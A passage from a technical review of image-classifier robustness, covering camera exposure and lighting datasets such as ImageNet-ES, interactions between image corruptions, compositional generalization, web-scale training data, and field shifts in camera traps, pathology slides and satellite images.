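The settings cluster in common ranges, such as f/2.8 to f/8, ISO 100 to 400, and shutter speeds of 1/30 to 1/125 of a second. The camera chose at least part of the exposure automatically in 72% of the photographs. Most of the training images are therefore probably well exposed, and their exposure values suggest well-lit rooms and outdoor scenes. The network that performed best at extreme exposures was trained on a subset of LAION, a web collection whose images have more varied exposures. This is consistent with networks performing worse at exposures that are rare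 in their training data, but this network is also one of the largest, which may have helped.

The surviving records aren't a random sample. Between 30% and 60% of images from curated sources such as Flickr and Wikipedia have them, compared with 1% to 6% of images in datasets collected from the web at large. About 95% of the usable records come from four of the 13 datasets. The survey covers fewer than 4% of ImageNet's images.

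### Photographs of screens and prints

SNAP covers only ten classes because arranging and photographing real objects takes a long time. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, for "environment and sensor", which covers 200 classes and was made by photographing ImageNet images displayed on a large screen.

The test set starts from 1,000 photographs. The camera rephotographed each one in an otherwise dark room with two ceiling lamps on, and again with them off. It used 27 manual settings, combining three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second), three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16) and three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000). It also took five automatic exposures in each light.

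The lamps have a limited effect on how a screen looks because it produces its own light. To create the ImageNet-ES Diverse dataset, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*) therefore printed the same 1,000 photographs on A4 plastic sheets. They photographed the prints at the same camera settings under six combinations of lamp strength and direction.

The table gives accuracy for six of the 12 networks tested and the average for all 12. "Manual" is the average over the 27 manual settings.

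| Network | Original photographs | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Print, automatic | Print, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50, more varied training | 87.0% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 66.3% | 33.6% | 21.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
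| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 90.7% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 34.2% | 21.4% |

The averages over manual settings depend heavily on which settings the researchers chose. Compared with the darkest setting, the brightest uses an aperture that lets in about 10 times as much light, keeps the shutter open 250 times as long, and amplifies the signal 64 times as much. This is a combined difference of about 160,000 times, or more than 17 stops. Many of the photographs are bound to be nearly black or nearly white, and a narrower range of settings would have produced higher averages.

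Automatic exposure did worse on screens than the average manual setting. The dark surroundings may have led the camera to overexpose the screen, but neither paper tests this. That explanation would fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that larger prints greatly raised accuracy under automatic exposure. On prints, automatic exposure did better than the average manual setting, probably because many manual settings were too dark for a surface that only reflects light.

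Photographing a screen needn't lower accuracy much by itself. With the best single manual setting for each network, Baek and colleagues got 80.1% accuracy from the ResNet-50, compared with 86.3% on the original photographs, and OpenCLIP-h lost no accuracy. The later paper used one setting for all the networks and both datasets, and average accuracy was 73.4% on screens and 58.3% on prints. A setting chosen for prints alone might do better on them. The researchers tried choosing camera settings to suit the model because of results like these.

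### How much the lamps matter

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of one CLIP network under each of six lights. The network classified 87.6% of the original photographs correctly, but only 34.9% to 39.4% of prints photographed with automatic exposure, depending on the light. Changing the light therefore accounts for less than 5 points of a loss of around 50.

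The display medium made a larger difference. Under the one lamp setting that both datasets share, the same network scored 50.9% on the screen and 38.5% on prints. Differences in accuracy between the datasets therefore reflect the display medium more than the lighting.

Automatic exposure also reduces the measured effect of the lamps, because the camera compensates for dimmer light. In ImageNet-ES, switching the lamps off changed accuracy by 2 to 4 points with automatic exposure but by up to 18 points at a fixed manual setting. Measuring the effect of the full change in brightness therefore requires fixed settings.

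Im and colleagues also tried to imitate different lighting and exposures digitally. They took seven methods that adapt a network, or its predictions, to unlabelled test images, and randomly changed the brightness, saturation and hue of the images those methods used. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 8 points on screens and changed by less than a point on prints. They conclude that digital edits can't fully reproduce the effects of changing the sensor settings, and that adapting a network after the photograph is taken can't recover information the sensor lost.

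However, missing information can't explain most of the loss for a weaker network. On the same automatic exposures of prints, the ResNet-50 scored 17.6% and DINOv2-g scored 62.8%, so at least 45 of the 68 points that the ResNet-50 lost must have another cause. On screens, DINOv2-g scored 84.3%, almost as high as the ResNet-50's 86.0% on the original photographs. The photographs of screens therefore contained nearly all the information the ResNet-50 needed to match its usual accuracy. DINOv2-g is a much larger network, so some of the difference may reflect the ResNet-50's smaller size as well as its training.

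### Digital corruption compared with real exposure

Many researchers measure robustness with ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of digital corruption, each at five strengths. Geirhos and colleagues used the same 15 kinds to test their networks.

Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways to test whether digital distortions are a good substitute for real camera effects. If they are, training that helps with one should also help with the other. The digital distortions in the table include colour changes and two stronger methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. For the camera images, they replaced half of the training photographs with pictures of the screen taken at various settings, leaving out some that were too distorted to identify.

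| Added to ordinary crops and flips | Original photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Digital distortions | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Camera images | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Each addition raised accuracy by about 6 points on the matching test and had little effect on the other. The network trained on digital distortions would look more robust on ImageNet-C, even though it was no better at classifying photographs taken at unusual camera settings.

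The fine-tuning experiment was small, using about 1,000 photographs, five per class. In the same paper, however, a ResNet-50 that had trained with the same two stronger methods scored 61.4% across the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. According to the paper, the higher-scoring network had also trained on a larger collection of images, which may account for some or all of its advantage. Digital distortions may still help with real exposure changes when a network trains on them at length.

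Training on some camera images partly matched the training data to the test data, and it recovered 6 of the 36 points that the network lost between the original photographs and ImageNet-ES. Those 6 points are a lower limit on the loss caused by the mismatch, because the network was trained on few camera images and the test set includes settings so extreme that some photographs show almost nothing.

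### Limits of studio photographs

A screen or print is flat, so moving a lamp can't cast new shadows on the pictured objects or reveal their surface relief. The original photograph also has its own lighting, noise and compression, and photographing it again adds a second set. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographs of screens may miss how light interacts with real, three-dimensional objects.

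SNAP avoids these problems by using real objects, but its 37,558 photographs show only 100 scenes. Each scene appears in an average of 376 photographs, so one unusual phone or tie can affect hundreds of results. With ten scenes per class, SNAP provides much stronger evidence about differences between exposures than between kinds of object.

SNAP and the two ImageNet-ES datasets each use a single Canon camera, so they can show the effect of changing a camera's settings but not of changing the sensor, lens or processing software. Office compares two cameras, but it has uncontrolled lighting and few objects. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that phones and webcams would be more relevant to practical use than their SLR, but are harder to control.

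## When several factors change at once

Most of the experiments so far change one factor at a time. But a cheap camera in a dark room produces photographs that are dim, noisy and blurred all at once. If the separate losses in accuracy added up, a developer could measure each one and predict the total.

### Whether the losses add up

The *interaction* between two factors is the drop in accuracy when both change, minus the sum of the drops when each changes alone. The figures below are invented examples for a classifier with 100 classes, where guessing gives 1% accuracy.

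| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 90% | 30% |
| Dim light | 50% | 3% |

Accuracy starts at 90%. Dim light alone lowers it by 40 points and blur alone by 60, for a sum of 100. Together they lower it by 87, so the interaction is −13. That isn't enough to show that the two factors do less harm together than expected, because accuracy could never have fallen by 100 points.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy of p, have no such floor. The odds of a right answer start at 9 to 1. Dim light alone divides them by 9, and blur alone divides them by 21. If the two effects were independent on this scale, together they would divide the odds by 189, leaving an accuracy of 4.5%. The actual accuracy is 3%, so the odds fell by a factor of 291. In log-odds, the joint drop is 5.67 and the separate drops sum to 5.24. The interaction is therefore +0.43, and each factor now seems to worsen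 the other's effect.

Log-odds don't fully solve the problem, because accuracy rarely falls far below chance. If blur alone had cut accuracy to 1%, dim light could hardly have lowered it further, and the interaction would be negative on both scales. Interactions are easiest to interpret when the changes are mild and all four accuracies are well above chance.

The sign of the interaction also doesn't show whether the images are missing information. Finding out still requires matched training, this time on images that are both dim and blurred. If a classifier trained that way scored 60% on such images, 57 of the 87 points would be mismatch loss.

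### When one factor causes another

Factors in real photographs also influence each other. Photographers raise the ISO in dim light, so in a simple comparison of ISO settings, some of the drop in accuracy at high ISO is due to the dim light.

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on bright scenes at low ISO and 80% at high ISO, and 60% and 50% on dim scenes. Raising the ISO costs 10 points in either light. Half of the scenes are bright, and photographers use a high ISO for 20% of the bright scenes and 80% of the dim ones. The high-ISO photographs then average 56% and the low-ISO ones 84%, a gap of 28 points. (These numbers are invented too.)

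Drenkow and colleagues correct for this with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. For a camera, arrows might run from lighting to exposure time, from exposure time to ISO, and from all three to the image. Their audit has four steps.

1. Draw the graph from what engineers know about the camera.
2. Use it to work out which other factors to hold constant when measuring a given one. For ISO in the example above, that is the lighting.
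3. Fit a statistical model that predicts, from the recorded factors, whether the classifier labels an image correctly.
4. For every image, change the factor of interest in that model, keep the factors from step 2 as they were, and average the change in the prediction.

The result estimates how accuracy would change if someone could set that factor to a new value in every photograph. In the ISO example, the estimated change would be 10 points rather than 28.

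To check the method on images where they knew the true effects, the researchers drew ten random graphs, each linking five digital corruptions so that the strength of one influenced the strength of others, and edited ImageNet photographs to match. On average, the audit's estimates were within one point of the true effects. When the researchers gave the audit graphs with up to four arrows missing or wrongly added, the average error rose by less than half a point.

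The table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet-50 loses when a corruption goes from absent to mild, either alone or within one of three mixtures. Dashes mark corruptions that a mixture doesn't contain.

| Corruption | Alone | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 10.6 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.7 | – | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Impulse noise | 29.1 | 7.0 | 12.4 | – |
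| Shot noise | 19.0 | 3.6 | – | 13.6 |
| Pixelation | 12.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | – |

Every corruption reduces accuracy less in a mixture than alone. The same is true for the two other networks tested, except in one case where the reductions are nearly equal. A floor effect probably explains much of this, since a corruption can't reduce accuracy further on images that another corruption has already made the network misclassify. Each corruption's effect in a mixture also includes the resulting changes in the other corruptions, so it doesn't isolate the interaction. Still, tests of single corruptions seem a poor guide to how much accuracy a developer would gain by removing one defect from photographs that have several.

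Drenkow and colleagues tested a graph of real camera settings only on rendered scenes, and only for object segmentation and motion estimation, not classification. Lighting had the largest effect on all six segmentation models, but the same lighting change raised the scores of four and lowered those of two. Lighting had an effect of 12.7 points on one model and 3.1 on another, although their average scores were almost equal (57.8 and 57.5).

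The researchers relied on simulated images because public image collections rarely include records of the camera settings. SNAP does include them, and its makers tried every combination of settings at both light levels, so high ISO isn't associated with dim light in that dataset.

### Combining three kinds of shift

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) describes shifts by how often attributes occur in training, alone or together.

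- *Spurious correlation:* two attributes go together in training but not in testing. For example, nearly all the squares are red.
- *Low-data drift:* some values are rare in training but not in testing.
- *Unseen data shift:* some values never occur in training.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on these shifts and their combinations. Most of their training sets came from five collections with labelled attributes, including coloured shapes, faces, and toys under five kinds of lighting. In the sets with a spurious correlation, only 1% of the images broke the pattern. The test sets contained every combination of attributes equally often.

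Two or three shifts together usually lowered accuracy more than one did. But a spurious correlation alone lowered it more than the other two shifts combined, and adding either of them made almost no further difference. This is expected, because a network that has learned to name the colour instead of the shape is already close to guessing, so a new background can't lower its accuracy much further. The comparison rests mainly on the coloured shapes and the faces, because the other collections had too few images to make the training sets equal in size.

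One shift can also weaken the effect of another. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), whose tests include skin-cancer images, reports that networks may rely less on a spurious cue when the test images contain unfamiliar patterns. For instance, a network that has learned to label red shapes as squares may have no color rule to apply to a purple shape.

More varied training usually raised accuracy. On the five labelled collections, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 62.4%. Randomly distorting the training images raised this to between 69% and 71%, and pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 81.5%. On three collections of field data, distortions alone lowered accuracy from 53.9% to between 49% and 52%. Pretraining alone raised it to 61.6%, and pretraining with distortions raised it to between 66% and 70%. Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple distortions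 work best overall, but for field data this is true only of pretrained networks.

### Testing on combinations left out of training

A network's training images may include every digit and every size, but no small 7. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested whether networks can classify combinations missing from their training images. They arranged the images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They withheld one cell from every row and column, and trained networks on some or all of the remaining cells.

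The researchers made one grid by shrinking MNIST digits to nine sizes and another by placing them in nine positions. They left out the 9s, so each grid had nine digits and 81 combinations, of which they withheld nine. They also used photographs of toy vehicles from six angles and rendered images of five car models. They kept the total number of training images the same, so including more combinations meant fewer images of each.

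Training on more combinations of category and viewpoint substantially improved accuracy on the withheld combinations and somewhat reduced it on those seen in training. The test images and the amount of training data stayed the same, so the accuracy gained on the withheld combinations had been lost to the mismatch between training and test images. However, the reported score combines accuracy on category and viewpoint, both of which the networks had to name, and accuracy on category alone didn't always rise steadily.

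Separate networks for each task performed much better on withheld combinations than one network for both. To find out why, Madan and colleagues scored each unit in the final convolutional layer for two properties.

- *Selectivity* is (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred category and b is its average for the others.
- *Invariance* is 1 minus the range of its activity across viewpoints of the preferred category.

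A unit that averages 0.8 for one car model and 0.2 for the others has a selectivity of 0.6. If its activity for that model stays between 0.7 and 0.9 from every angle, its invariance is 0.8. The unit's overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. Typical scores rose as training included more combinations, and they were higher in the separate networks. This correlation fits the idea that selective, invariant units help a network handle new combinations, but doesn't prove it.

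Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) report less encouraging results in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models to estimate attributes such as size, position and colour. They used about 30% of each image collection for training and the rest for testing, and chose which images to withhold in three ways.

| Test | Example of training images | Example of test images |
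|---|---|---|
| Composition | Small hearts, large squares | Large hearts, small squares |
| Interpolation | Small and large hearts | Medium hearts |
| Extrapolation | Small and medium hearts | Large hearts |

All the models had trouble with at least some of these tests. Performance fell most on real photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. Models trained on a random 30% of the same photographs did much better, so a lack of information in the photographs can't be the main cause of the drop. Pretraining on other photographs seemed to help somewhat.

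When a single attribute was outside the training range, the models usually still estimated the others well, but their estimate of the unfamiliar one was too close to the training average. For example, if the training sizes averaged 3, a typical error would be to estimate an object of size 6 as 4. A classifier might therefore still recognise an object whose size it misjudges. Schott and colleagues didn't test this for unfamiliar shapes, because shapes have no natural order to extrapolate along.

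Both papers test classifiers on new combinations of familiar values. Schott and colleagues removed a whole corner of the range of attributes from training, while Madan and colleagues scattered the missing combinations so that every category and viewpoint still appeared equally often. Classifiers probably generalize more easily to missing combinations when they are scattered.

### Sorting the errors on ordinary photographs

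Attributes can also help explain errors on unaltered photographs. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with three typical ones of the same class. The annotators chose from 16 possible differences, such as pose, texture and darkness, and described the image in words. The researchers used the description to pick one main difference per photograph.

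They then calculated an error ratio, which is a model's error rate on photographs with a given main difference, divided by its error rate on all photographs. One vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios slightly above 2 for texture, objects blocking the view, and unusual subtypes such as a different breed, so it misclassified about a third of the photographs in each of these groups. Most of the other models had similar weaknesses. Error ratios were lower for darker and brighter photographs, but ImageNet contains few extreme exposures, and brightness was the main difference in fewer than 1% of the photographs.

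These ratios don't show that texture caused the errors. A photograph with an unusual texture may also show an unusual shape, just as a high-ISO photograph may also be dim. The original ImageNet labels are also less accurate for the difficult groups, so some answers counted as errors may be correct.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with random distortions of different strengths to see how training changes these weaknesses. Random changes to colour and brightness lowered the ratios for unusual colours and dark photographs but raised the ratio for pose. The researchers conclude that this training hurts robustness to pose.

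We can't tell from the ratio alone whether the networks got worse at pose or only better at other things; we would need the error rates themselves. Suppose 25% of all photographs and 20% of those with an unusual pose are misclassified, which gives a ratio of 0.80. If colour changes in training cut the overall error to 24.4% and leave the pose error unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.82. The reported change in the pose ratio is about this small, and the ratio stayed below 1, so unusual poses remained easier to classify than the average photograph.

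Blurring the training images lowered the ratio for texture but again raised it for pose. Stronger cropping lowered the ratio for pose and partly visible objects but raised it for objects that look small. The last result fits Touvron and colleagues' finding that cropping makes objects look larger in training than in testing.

When real photographs are labelled by a single factor, the effects of several factors can also be wrongly attributed to that one. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow, rain or fog in gradually increasing amounts. They compared the results with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs labelled by weather. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary OOD-CV photographs kept about 95% accuracy until the generated weather became fairly heavy. Even then, it did better than on real photographs of the same weather.

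The researchers suggest that the real photographs also differ in size, quality and noise. If so, part of the performance drop that seems to come from weather actually comes from resolution or the camera. The generated weather may also be milder than real weather.

Dünkel and colleagues also found that the ranking of models can change with the strength of a shift. As they made images look more like paintings, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other networks at first and more later. An interaction measured at one strength may therefore not hold at another.

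### What web-scale models have already seen

Models trained on web images do well on drawings, dim photographs and many other unusual images. This may be because they learned general rules that work for new combinations of factors, or because their training data included many similar images.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how many drawings, paintings and other renditions appear in LAION. They labelled thousands of web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and ran it on 200 million LAION images. At least 7.9% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. Earlier research had removed near-copies of the test images from LAION and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

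They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three collections of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing under a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. At least 23 points of the first model's loss on renditions were therefore mismatch loss. The true figure may be higher, because the filter was about 98% precise and could have left around a million other images among the photographs.

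On most of the rendition test sets, models trained only on photographs stayed at roughly 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally many random web images, even as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Photographs still helped, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But much of CLIP's success with drawings comes from training on drawings.

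Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for how much it differs from ImageNet. Fine-tuning helped less, or hurt more, on datasets that differed more (a correlation of −0.76). However, the score averages a measure of the images and a measure of the class names. The image measure alone had a correlation of only −0.10, compared with −0.61 for the class names. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of unfamiliar classes than about the effect of unfamiliar light, texture or cameras.

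In a second experiment, they tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles, by training it until it represented those images much like random noise. Accuracy on the sketches fell to 45.5%, against 57.2% for a model with the same extra training but no forgetting. The forgetting wasn't limited to unusual styles, since accuracy also fell from 80.7% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs and from 49.7% to 45.5% on average across the 33 other datasets. A model that has learned to confuse sketches with noise may also perform worse than one that never saw a sketch. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained from scratch are therefore much better evidence.

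### From viewpoint and drawings to resolution and light

None of these experiments includes low resolution or dim light for only some classes. The MNIST grid with nine sizes comes closest, because shrinking a digit also removes detail. The toys in Jeon and colleagues' study vary in lighting, but the main results average over lighting and other attributes.

What a network learns about lighting may transfer between classes more easily than what it learns about viewpoint. The side of a car has parts that are invisible from the front, so a network trained only on front views must infer what the side looks like. Uniform dimming changes a car and a mug in the same reversible way, so training on dim mugs should also help with dim cars. The argument is weaker for shadows, coloured lamps and very dim scenes.

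Training a network on low-resolution images of some classes can make it rely on coarse shapes. This may help it recognize other classes, but not those that look the same once the images are shrunk.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for other kinds of image, but warn that some shifts would be hard to define precisely enough to filter out. Dim and low-resolution photographs are likely examples, since no clear line separates them from ordinary ones. Their collection of photographs probably still contains many dim images, so it can't show how well CLIP would perform if trained without them.

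## Evidence from hospitals, camera traps and other field data

When a classifier is used somewhere new, nobody controls which factors change. A new wildlife camera has its own background, light and mix of animals, and a new hospital has its own dyes, scanner and patients.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes photographs when it senses heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained convolutional networks on images from ten sites, then tested them on images taken on other days at the same sites and on images from nine new sites. The table leaves out photographs with no animals.

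| Input | Known sites | New sites | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 80.9% | 59.0% | 22.0 points |
| Crop around the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11.4 points |

The two test sets have similar overall mixes of animals, so label shift probably doesn't explain the loss. However, each site has its own typical animals and a background that hardly changes, so a network can learn to associate the background with those animals. Cropping removes most of the background and halves the loss in percentage points, which fits this explanation. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, and even with cropping, the error rate more than doubles at new sites.

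The researchers didn't train a network on the new sites, so the usual subtraction isn't possible. But networks were almost as accurate on crops from new sites as on whole photographs from known ones. The new photographs therefore contained enough information to avoid nearly all of the 22-point loss, at least once someone had marked the animal. Locating animals also transferred better than identifying them, with networks' scores on a standard detection measure falling only from about 77 to 71 at new sites.

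*WILDS* includes a larger test with 182 classes (one of them "empty") and 243 training cameras. Its main score is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a species is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of images the network labels as that species that actually show it, and R is the share of images showing that species that the network labels correctly.

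| Test images | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, other days | 75.7% | 47.0 |
| 32 new cameras, also used to choose the settings | 62.7% | 37.4 |
| 48 other new cameras | 71.6% | 31.0 |

Of the two groups of new cameras, the group of 48 has higher accuracy but lower macro F1, partly because the groups differ in their share of empty frames and in which species appear. The drops of 4 points in accuracy and 16 points in macro F1 on new cameras therefore depend on the animals as well as the images.

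### Colour by day, infrared by night

Many camera traps take colour photographs by day and switch to an infrared lamp at night, which produces grey images. Others use a white flash and record colour at night too. Beery and colleagues' sites include both types. Converting a daytime photograph to grey imitates an infrared image poorly, because fur that looks dark in visible light may reflect infrared strongly.

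Night images usually have other defects too. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same collection, lists poor illumination and motion blur from slow shutter speeds. Beery and colleagues' accuracy figures combine day and night, so they don't show how much of the loss infrared causes. The training data included infrared images, but some combinations could still be new to the network, such as a white-flash image of a species whose night images in training were all infrared.

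### Wildlife classifiers in 2026

In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) compared current classifiers on 20,212 British images collected by volunteers. The classifiers included DeepFaune, from a French consortium; SpeciesNet, which covers more than 2,000 labels worldwide; and DeepFaune-UK, a version of DeepFaune that Fergus fine-tuned on British animals.

| Classifier | Exact species | Broader groups accepted |
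|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune 1.5 | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

DeepFaune's 35-point difference between the columns comes from its labels. For example, it outputs "squirrel" where the test label is "grey squirrel". Someone who compared only exact species could easily mistake this mismatch for a failure on British photographs.

DeepFaune-UK had a macro F1 of 99.4 on held-out crops from its own archive and 85.7 on the new images. Excluding two species with only three new images each would raise the second figure to about 92. The new test also includes errors by the program that finds the animals. It marked an animal in 848 of the 2,857 empty photographs, and the classifier could not label those photographs as empty.

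The accuracy of current models still varies greatly between sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, on 546 camera traps. The model received a list of the species expected at each site but no site-specific training. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

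The researchers then fine-tuned the model on images from every period at a site, which is close to matched training. At 214 of the 546 sites, this made it less accurate on that site's held-out images. This was probably because the two most common species make up about 71% of the training images at an average site, not because those sites had no avoidable loss. When the researchers corrected for class frequencies and adjusted far fewer weights, the model improved at 474 sites. On 20 sites chosen to cover the range, average accuracy rose from 75.8% to 90.4%, so at least 14.6 percentage points of the original error were avoidable.

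Even a fixed camera's images change with the seasons. When Jeon, Tian and colleagues trained only on past images and tested on the next period, the improved method averaged 82.2% on the same 20 sites, about 8 points below the model that scored 90.4%. Change over time may explain much of the difference, but the higher-scoring model had also trained on more images.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

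To look for cancer, laboratories dye thin slices of tissue and scan the slides. The strength of the dye and the colour response of the scanner vary. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows tissue images from several Dutch hospitals, and one hospital's images are noticeably more purple than another's.

*WILDS* uses 50 slides from five of these hospitals, cut into patches of 96×96 pixels. The classifier must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half of the patches do, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained a convolutional network ten times on slides from three hospitals.

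| Test patches | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Other patches from the training slides | 93.2% |
| Fourth hospital, also used to choose the settings | 84.9% |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% |

The 23-point loss probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change of hospital. The researchers chose the fifth hospital for the final test because its patches looked the most different, and the in-domain patches come from slides that also supplied training patches. Differences between the patients may also account for some of the loss.

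Adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training set raised accuracy on its other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least 11.9 points of the lost accuracy therefore came from the mismatch between the original training data and the fifth hospital's slides, and adding more of those slides might have recovered more.

Researchers can scan the same slides on several machines to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the dye. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study that did this. The models' AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, stayed largely stable. But their calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, changed with the scanner.

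This can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose a model scores tumour patches 0.8 and healthy ones 0.2, and calls anything above 0.5 a tumour. If another scanner halves every score, tumours get 0.4 and healthy patches 0.1. The AUC is still perfect, but the model misses every tumour, and its accuracy on a balanced test falls from 100% to 50%. Moving the cut-off to 0.25 would restore full accuracy, so all of the loss is mismatch loss.

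### Current pathology models

Pathology foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on many tissue images and then adapt to particular tasks. They still record where a slide came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study of ten such models in which the hospital could be predicted from the internal numbers of nine with 93% to 99% accuracy. The same study traced classification errors to similarities between slides from the same hospital, which suggests that the models also use this information when they classify.

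A later study of 20 models, also summarised there, scored how far biological differences outweigh hospital differences in those numbers. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports an average score of 0.72 for ten models before additional training and 0.87 after it. These scores don't measure accuracy, so they don't show how many diagnoses would change. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) also found that the models' outputs depend on the scanner.

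The evidence on whether larger models or more training data improve robustness is mixed. In the 20-model study, robustness rose with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69). The study that rescanned identical slides found that neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. Both findings may be right, because the hospitals in the 20-model study differ in dyes and patients as well as scanners, while rescanning a slide changes only the scanner.

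### Satellite and street images

*WILDS* also includes satellite images with 62 kinds of building and land use. The researchers trained classifiers on images from 2002 to 2013. Accuracy in the worst-performing of five world regions was 57.4% on other images from those years and 32.8% on images from 2016 to 2018. In a separate comparison, including later images in the training set raised accuracy on the later period from 32.3% to 48.6%, so about 16 of the 25 points lost were avoidable.

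New construction and changes in the images themselves could each explain part of this loss. Region matters about as much as time. On the later images, one network scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which has far fewer images in the collection.

Mapping companies photograph the same streets repeatedly, so researchers can compare images of one place taken at different times. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) uses Google images of 757 kerbside positions in five US cities, taken between 2007 and 2023, to study how reliably vision-language models measure urban change. If a model's answer changes between two visits, the street may have changed, or only the light or the camera. The researchers therefore also repeat the measurement on an identical photograph, on altered versions of one scene, and on different views from one panorama. The test on the identical photograph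 shows how much the answers vary when the image stays the same.

A change of location does not always lower accuracy. *WILDS* selected datasets with large losses and left out a collection of driving photographs because changing the location caused no appreciable drop. Its results therefore show that large losses occur in the field, but not how common they are.

### When source and target accuracy rise together

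A developer usually has labelled images from the source and few or none from the target. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether models that score higher on the source also score higher on the target. They trained models ranging from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy.

The points often fall close to a straight line, especially after a probit transformation of both accuracies. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. The transformation Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy back into z, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The fitted line is

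Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

If a is 0.5 and b is 0, a model with 97.7% source accuracy has a z of 2 on the source and 1 on the target, so its target accuracy is 84.1%. Raising source accuracy by about 2 points, to 99.9%, would raise target accuracy by about 10 points, to 93.9%.

In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed target scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

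| Source and target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and its rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with digital fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images brightened | 0.940 | 519 |
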